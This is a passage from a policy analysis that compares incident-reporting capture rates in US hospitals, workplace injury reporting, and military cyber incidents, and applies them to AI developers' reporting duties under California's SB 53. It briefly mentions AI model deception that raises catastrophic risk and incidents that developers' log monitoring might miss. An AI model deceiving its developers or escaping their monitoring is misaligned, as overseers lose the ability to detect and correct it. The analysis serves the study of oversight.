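Most of the penalties also came too late to affect how the company handled the incident. The exception was California's suspension of Cruise's permit, which came 22 days after the crash. Cruise described the dragging in a report to NHTSA ten days later. NHTSA had also begun investigating the cars by then, so the suspension may not be the only reason for the correction. California can't impose a similar suspension under SB 53, because frontier developers don't need a permit.

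### Why these cases give no failure rate

All four cases are well known because reporting failed and someone found out. Companies don't hire law firms to review crash reports that they filed fully and on time. NHTSA has received several thousand reports under the Standing General Order, and most have attracted no attention. A reader who knew only about Cruise and Tesla would probably think compliance is worse than it is.

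The same selection also leaves out the most successful concealment. If Uber's new chief executive had kept his predecessor's secret, or if the Melton family had settled before their engineer opened the switches, neither company would be in the table. The two biases work in opposite directions, and case histories can't show which is larger. The mix of causes is also unreliable, because deliberate cover-ups may be rare but attract prosecutors, or common but usually successful.

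The cases show that particular failures can happen even in large companies with lawyers, written procedures and a regulator watching. Establishing how common these failures are would require an independent count of events.

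## How many incidents get reported when someone else keeps count

In US hospitals, workplaces and the military, auditors and researchers have compared incident reports with a separate record of events. Two groups have tried something similar with AI. These comparisons can produce a capture rate, which is the share of reportable events that were reported, but the rate is only as accurate as the separate record.

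### Harm to hospital patients

The most careful count comes from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). It randomly sampled 780 of the roughly one million patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm. Doctors then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. The inspectors asked each hospital whether its incident-reporting system had recorded the event.

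Every hospital that replied had an incident-reporting system. According to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), these systems captured an estimated 14% of events, or 40 of the 293 for which hospitals gave answers. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

Hospital administrators, not the staff, explained the missing reports. They thought that for 62% of all events, staff had not thought there was anything to report. Often nobody had made a visible error, the harm was a known side effect, or it was slight or very common. Another 25% were events that staff usually did report, and the administrators suspected that people had lacked time or assumed a colleague would do it. These explanations are guesses by people responsible for the systems. They did not list fear of blame, although research on nurses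 suggests that it matters.

None of the 34 hospitals that the inspectors interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report. Staff had broad instructions to report any harm and training on a few specific types. They reported every patient fall, a frequent subject of safety campaigns, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. This supports naming specific events in a clause, as Gomez and colleagues propose for AI.

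The main weakness is that the hospitals answered about two years after the events. HHS OIG acknowledges that some may have lost reports or held them back for fear of liability, which would make 14% too low. The figure also doesn't measure lawbreaking, because federal rules required hospitals to track harm to patients but not to use incident reports to do it.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found some improvement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether the remaining 16% had been captured. Hospitals were no more likely to have captured severe events than temporary harm. Staff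 had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and according to TechTarget, they could not separate the harm from the patient's underlying disease in another 20%.

The 35% figure also counts events caught by other surveillance systems, and hospitals found most of the captured events by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time. The rise from 14% therefore doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report. AI developers may also come to capture a larger share of incidents this way, since automated monitors can flag events that no employee would have mentioned.

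### Three reports and three capture rates

The 293 events from 2008 also show how much a capture rate depends on which events one counts. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) checked whether the same events had been reported to state authorities and found that the states had received three reports. About half of the states ran a reporting system, and most of those required reports only on certain serious events.

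| Events counted | Number | Reports to a state | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm to patients | 293 | 3 | 1% |
| Harm that the state required the hospital to report | 35 | 3 | 9% |
| Reportable harm that the hospital had itself recorded | 4 | 3 | 75% |

All three percentages are correct, but only the 9% measures how much of the reportable harm a regulator hears about. The 1% makes the hospitals look worse than they were, because no state had asked for most of those reports. The 75% leaves out every event that a hospital failed to notice, so it makes reporting look more complete than it was.

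An AI reporting clause whose deadline starts at discovery resembles the last row, because it also leaves out events the developer never notices.

Hospitals had 94 patient harm events from 2018 on record, and 15 of them met the criteria for a report to a state or to the federal agency that runs Medicare. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported five of the 15. States should have received eight reports but received one. Two of the events that never reached a state had contributed to a patient's death. These data don't support HHS OIG's 2012 conclusion, based on four events, that hospitals mostly failed to identify events and rarely neglected to report ones they knew about.

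Some hospitals had misjudged the criteria. One didn't report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Other hospitals could not say whether they had reported an event, and HHS OIG counted those as unreported, so the count of five reported events may be slightly too low. Fifteen events are a small sample, but they show that recording an incident internally doesn't ensure that the authorities hear about it.

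### Severe injuries at work

Since 2015, US employers have had 24 hours to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), or the state agency that does its job, when a work injury leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or an overnight hospital stay. These injuries are hard to miss and leave little to interpret, so one might expect employers to report nearly all of them.

All 134 hospitals in Michigan send the state records of work-related admissions, so employers' reports can be checked against them. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, matched the two sets of records for 2016 to 2018 by worker's name, company, date and type of injury. They found 2,887 injured workers in at least one set. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6%, and the rate did not improve significantly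 over the three years.

That figure probably makes employers' reporting look more complete than it was, because the total leaves out every worker who was on neither list. A stricter measure uses only the hospital records, which list 2,238 workers. Employers had reported 611 of them, or 27%. If the two lists were independent, the true number of injured workers would be about 4,600 (1,260 × 2,238 / 611).

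The lists are probably not independent. Workers whose employers had reported them tended to have longer hospital stays, so serious cases may have been more likely to appear on both lists, which would put the true rate below 27%. Failed matches would have the opposite effect. The hospital list also lacked 649 workers whom employers had correctly reported. Reilly and colleagues think that hospitals had sometimes not recorded workers' compensation as the insurer, or had missed some of the diagnostic codes the state asked for. If the records of 134 hospitals can miss that many overnight admissions, a list of AI incidents compiled from news stories will miss much more.

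Reporting varied widely by company size and industry. Companies with at least 250 employees reported 68% of cases, and those with ten or fewer reported 33%. Both figures are too high because they leave out companies whose size the researchers couldn't establish, most of which had not reported. Counting only cases on the hospital list, the rates fall to 48% and 18%, still without those companies. Manufacturers reported 65% of their cases and farms 8%.

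Employers also filed 257 reports that the rule didn't require, about one in six of the total, on events such as heart attacks and emergency department visits. The Frontier Model Forum worries that broad reporting duties for AI would bury serious reports among trivial ones. In Michigan, there were far fewer unnecessary reports than missing ones.

Department of Labor OIG's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018) repeats an estimate by OSHA's former head that employers fail to report half or more of severe injuries. The auditors didn't do their own count. The best count they cite is from Massachusetts, where health officials looked for amputations in workers' compensation claims. Among the most serious cases, employers had reported 38 of 120 (32%) to OSHA. That sample is small, and it leaves out workers who never made a claim.

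The former head of OSHA said many small and mid-sized employers failed to report because they didn't know about the rule, while others thought not reporting would bring little penalty. That second belief had some basis, since auditors examined 21 reports that had arrived between two and 47 days after the incident and found that OSHA should have imposed a penalty for 17 of them. The usual penalty for not reporting had by then risen from $1,000 to $5,000.

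The auditors recommended that OSHA penalise every late report. On its own, that could discourage late reporting, because an employer who has already missed the deadline would face a certain fine for reporting and only a small chance of one for saying nothing. Fines for lateness work better if the agency also looks for employers who never report. OSHA replied that it could do little more of that without much more money or new powers to share data. The recommendation on detecting missing reports was still open in May 2025.

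### Cyber incidents in the US military

The Defense Department's rules for cyber incidents are closer in subject to the AI clauses. Teams that protect the department's networks must enter each incident in a central database within 6 to 24 hours of discovery. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) examined the 12,077 incidents those teams entered from 2015 to 2021.

The discovery date was missing from 91% of the reports, so nobody could tell whether those reports had met a deadline that starts at discovery. 68% of the reports didn't state how the attacker had got in. Carelessness explains only part of the gap, because the department's manual required 46 items of information, but the database made only 13 compulsory and had no field for some of the others. Two of the teams, which had entered 69% of the incidents, told GAO they entered nothing until an incident was over.

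SB 53 has a similar flaw. It requires a developer's report to California to include the date of the incident, but not the date the developer discovered it, which is when the 15-day reporting period starts.

GAO also looked for evidence that the teams had told the right commanders, and found none for an estimated 47% of incidents, give or take 10 percentage points. Some commanders may have been told without a record being kept, for example by phone. GAO found evidence of notification in 81% of cases where the team had worked out how the incident affected operations, compared with 40% of the others. Teams that have assessed the damage probably find it easier to see who needs to know.

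These figures cover only incidents that reached the database, and GAO had no separate count of those that didn't, so they are not capture rates. It came closest with 30 intrusions and denial-of-service attacks that the teams had marked as possible enemy or anomalous activity. A 2017 order required the teams to also send commanders a more urgent report on each one. GAO found that they had done so for only one of the 30. The teams had recorded all 30 in the database, but their manual was five years older than the order and didn't explain the second report. An AI developer with one plan for security incidents and another for misalignment could have the same problem.

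Defence contractors had 72 hours to report incidents that affected military information. GAO estimated that 51% of their reports arrived more than four days after discovery and 20% more than 20 days after. In 55% of the reports, the contractor didn't yet know whether the attack had succeeded. Officials told GAO that expecting complete information within three days was unrealistic and that they generally cared more about completeness than speed. Contractors thought three days was reasonable for a first notice.

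By January 2026 the department had carried out four of GAO's six recommendations. GAO credits it with making specific officials responsible for overseeing reports, sharing contractors' incidents more widely and recording when it tells people that their personal data has leaked. GAO also closed the recommendation on contractors' late reports because the department now gives contractors briefings and free security services. GAO published no new figure for how many reports are late. The two recommendations still open cover the mismatch between the manual and the database, and the procedures for reporting critical incidents. GAO had identified these as the causes of the blank fields and the 29 missing reports.

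### AI incidents in securities filings

No one has compared AI developers' incident reports with an independent count, so researchers have used other public documents. US-listed companies must tell investors about material matters, meaning those important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. *Whose Risks Count?* checked whether a company's filings mention the type of harm that occurred in an incident, even if they never mention the incident itself.

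Most omissions probably don't breach securities law, which protects investors rather than the people an AI system harms. A chatbot can seriously harm one person without affecting a very large company's profits. The study therefore measures how far filings warn investors about the kinds of harm that AI causes, not how often companies break a duty to report.

Of 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved a company registered with the US securities regulator. The analysis included 1,901 of these, because it required filings from before and after the incident. Even when the researchers grouped harms into seven broad domains, 42% of incidents had no match in the filings. When they counted any mention of any harm from AI as a match, 26% had none.

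The matches are mostly sound, since two independent coders agreed with 89 of the 94 they checked. But almost half of the valid ones depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A regulator couldn't learn what happened, when or to whom from a sentence warning that "our AI may produce harmful results."

### AI incidents coded against three frameworks

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of compliance in accounts of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They selected the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built on press reports and similar sources. They used software to search the accounts for keywords relating to duties in the EU AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. For 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the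 monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system goes on the market. Of the incidents they judged serious enough to need a report to the authorities, they found no evidence of a report for 82.9%.

The missing evidence may have an innocent explanation. Journalists write about what an AI system did, and rarely about how its maker monitored it. Reports to regulators are usually confidential, so the study would count an incident as unreported even if the company had filed a report on time. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that public silence can come from a failure of governance or just from a lack of public information. But they treat silence inconsistently, because they classed 92.2% of the cases under the GDPR as having insufficient evidence but treated most of the silence about monitoring as non-compliance.

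The more serious problem is that the study applied the EU AI Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems to all 480 incidents, wherever and whenever they happened. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, but its monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems had not started to apply when the study appeared in May 2026. Even once they apply, they will cover only high-risk systems in the EU market. The 77.1% is therefore best read as the share of incidents in which the public record doesn't mention monitoring.

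The study found at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty in 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But the researchers used the method of detection as one of the signs of compliance with that duty, so much of the difference results from how they coded the incidents. The difference therefore can't show that better monitoring leads to better reporting.

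### From these figures to AI developers

The table gathers the results. "At most" marks studies that published only the share with no match or no evidence.

| Events | Separate record | Captured or reported | Share | Did a duty to report exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to hospital patients, 2008 | Doctors' review of records | 40 of 293 | 14% | Only to track harm |
| Harm to hospital patients, 2018 | Doctors' review of records | 94 of 266 | 35% | Only to track harm |
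| Harm reportable to a state, 2008 | Doctors' review of records | 3 of 35 | 9% | Yes |
| Reportable harm on hospitals' own records, 2018 | Hospitals' answers to inspectors | 5 of 15 | 33% | Yes |
| Serious amputations, Massachusetts | Compensation claims | 38 of 120 | 32% | Yes |
| Hospitalised workers, Michigan | Hospital records | 611 of 2,238 | 27% | Yes |
| Hospitalised workers, Michigan | Both lists combined | 1,260 of 2,887 | 44% | Yes |
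| Critical military cyber incidents | The military's own database | 1 of 30 | 3% | Yes, but the manual didn't explain it |
| AI incidents, counting any mention of harm from AI | List of AI incidents | Not given | At most 74% | Only if material |
| AI incidents, by broad type of harm | List of AI incidents | Not given | At most 58% | Only if material |
| AI incidents, monitoring | Incident database | Not given | At most 23% | No, not yet in force |
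| Serious AI incidents, reports to authorities | Incident database | Not given | At most 17% | No, not yet in force |

Where a duty to report clearly existed, the capture rates in the table range from 3% to 44%, and the three that cover more than 100 events range from 27% to 44%. The AI rows aren't comparable with these, because for most of those incidents no one was required to file the report the researchers were looking for.

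Some differences suggest that AI developers report more than about a third of what they should. Frontier developers are large companies with legal departments that follow the rules closely, and in Michigan large companies reported far more than small ones, though perhaps still only half of their cases. Developers also keep more detailed logs than a hospital can keep of a patient's stay, so they can find an old incident by searching, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

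Other differences suggest that developers report a smaller share of incidents than employers do. An employer can easily tell that a worker has lost a finger, but under SB 53 a developer must judge whether a model's deception has materially increased catastrophic risk. Hospitals also keep their own records of injured workers, whereas an incident inside a developer's network may leave no record elsewhere. Researchers can calculate a capture rate only where a second record exists. Anyone who hides an event is also most likely to get caught there, so reporting may be worse where no such record exists.

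Capture rates are also hard to measure when incidents are rare. If a developer had ten reportable incidents in a year, one missing report would change its capture rate by ten percentage points. Drawing patients at random worked for the inspectors because care had harmed about a quarter of them. If one agent run in a million contained a reportable incident, a random sample of 780 runs would almost certainly contain none. Someone counting AI incidents would have to search the logs for suspicious activity instead, and would miss the same kinds of incidents as OpenAI's own review.
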